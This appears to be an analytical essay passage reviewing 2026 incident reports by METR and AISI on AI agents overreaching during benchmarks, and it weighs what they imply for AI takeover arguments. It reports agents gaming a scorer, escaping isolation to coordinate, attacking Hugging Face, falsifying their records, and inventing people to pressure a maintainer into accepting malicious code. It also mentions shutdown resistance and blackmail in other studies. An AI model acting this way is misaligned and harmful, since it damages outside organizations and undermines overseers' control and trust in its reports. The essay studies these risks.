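In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main independent account. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

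They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed, because the people who built the benchmark had unintentionally included programs without a usable weakness. By their estimate, these made up about 30 to 40 percent of the programs. The agents set out to trick the scorer instead. They had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

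METR had AI tools label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

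The third row is the clearest sign of convergence, because two thirds of these agents sought the same general-purpose means even though they had different tasks. By July 13 the group had also obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems, though METR doesn't know whether the agents used them.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their assignment. METR found that ethical doubts only rarely changed what they did, although one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered the email social engineering. An agent that helps attack a company but won't send a manipulative email fits Amodei's description of messy motives better than that of a single-minded maximizer. METR's scan found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

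Some agents also risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." This is evidence against a built-in drive to survive, but it is compatible with instrumental convergence, under which survival matters to an agent only as long as it serves a goal.

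Of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and most were reading the same messages. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence about AI systems in general than agreement among 500 separately trained models would be. One researcher suggested that the agents also joined because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases.

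METR acknowledges that its review relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and that it had no time to check the labels in the table carefully. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### The British tests

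The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience later that month while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs (8.2 percent), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

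In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

As in *Instrumental Choices*, the models differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The 21 percent is hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

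AISI says the agents overreached because they were trying to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the assignment. But AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also overreached in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told them not to target people, and AISI can't yet say when they understood that the people were real. None of them tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

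### Overreach or lasting control?

For each result, the table shows the strongest claim it supports and the systems it covers. The claims are all pursuit claims about particular means.

| Result | What the systems pursued | Which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment study | Avoiding shutdown, by harming someone | Models from several developers, in fictional scenarios |
| Schlatter and colleagues | Staying on until a task was finished | Three of thirteen models, or mainly one after clearer instructions |
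| *SysAdmin* | Power beyond the needs of the task, but rarely | Leading models of 2026 |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Forbidden shortcuts that helped with the task | Eight of ten models, mainly two |
| METR | Access and information that might help agents pass | Mostly copies of one research model |
| AISI | Completing a task by deceiving or attacking outsiders | Two of seven models, mainly one |

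To show that a system was seeking lasting control, we would want to see it keep power it no longer needed for its task, or do its task worse to gain power. In most of these cases, the agent stopped when the task was done or the run ended. The agents that left messages and accounts for others come closest to an exception, because the messages and accounts remained after those agents stopped. But they left them to help other agents with the same benchmark or challenge.

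Defenders of the high-confidence arguments can reply that this distinction is less reassuring than it seems. The machine in Yudkowsky and Soares's book also takes control only because control serves its goals, which are open-ended. On this view, an agent that attacks a company to pass a test is already doing what the theory predicts, but for a small goal. The attack on Hugging Face also resembles the behaviour Yudkowsky describes when he argues that a strong optimizer of ratings would try to control whatever produces the ratings.

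This reply is fair. The incidents support the premise that capable systems find plans for reaching their goals and carry them out, even over known objections, but they aren't evidence that training produces open-ended goals. The agents were trying to pass one benchmark, and an agent with such a limited goal gains little from permanent control of anything. The danger grows if developers give such persistent agents larger and longer assignments, such as making a company as profitable as possible.

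### What weaker systems show about stronger ones

Critics can point to how much the rates vary. In the same situations, GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut and Gemini 3 Flash took one about one time in six. New training ended the blackmail, and an added instruction nearly ended shutdown resistance in two of the three models that had shown it most. If nearly all capable systems strongly tended to seek power, the rates shouldn't depend so much on the developer and the wording. Thorstad suggests reading most of Schlatter's results as evidence against widespread resistance.

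This is strong evidence against a near-universal tendency in current systems. It is also some evidence that developers' choices matter, which would be harder to explain if nobody could shape an AI's goals.

The defenders' best answer is that the tests examined the wrong kind of system. The high-confidence arguments are about misaligned systems able to defeat humanity, and none of the tested models could do that. By the reasoning in Yudkowsky's item 14, a system with terrible goals would behave well until it could win, so the theory predicts good behavior in a weak system.

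The answer is correct, but if present systems are the wrong reference class when they behave well, they are also the wrong one when they ignore a shutdown notice or attack Hugging Face. People worried about takeover use such results. For example, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a list of references for a video about the book, cites Schlatter and colleagues' experiments under the question of how realistic the Sable story is.

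If incidents of overreach in weak systems count in favor of the theory, a clean record would have counted against it. Suppose you start with a 50 percent probability that present methods produce systems that would take over once they could, and that overreach in weak systems has a 50 percent chance of appearing if this is true and a 25 percent chance if it isn't. Seeing overreach should then raise your probability to 67 percent, and seeing none should have lowered it to 40 percent.

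Seeing a behaviour can change the probability much more than not seeing it does. If a behaviour has a 2 percent chance of appearing in systems that would take over and only a 0.1 percent chance in those that wouldn't, seeing it raises the probability from 50 to 95 percent, while not seeing it lowers the probability only to 49.5. A defender could hope for evidence of this kind, but systems that wouldn't take over must almost never show the behaviour. Overreach doesn't qualify, because an impossible task or a conflicting instruction can produce it in a system that has no goal beyond the task.

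The results also don't show a clear trend toward more dangerous behavior as systems become more capable. In Schlatter's tests, the three most capable models resisted shutdown the most. But GPT-5.5, a successor to one of them, took no forbidden shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, and the smaller and larger Gemini models took them about equally often. Because these are different tests, they can't settle whether there is a trend. A better comparison would give the same tests to successive models from one developer, including tests in which the model had good reason to believe it could gain lasting control and get away with it.

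The defenders would have much stronger evidence if an agent sacrificed success at its assigned task to gain control it could keep afterward. None of these studies reports such an agent. The closest cases are the OpenAI agents that gave up their own runs, but they did so that other agents could pass a test.
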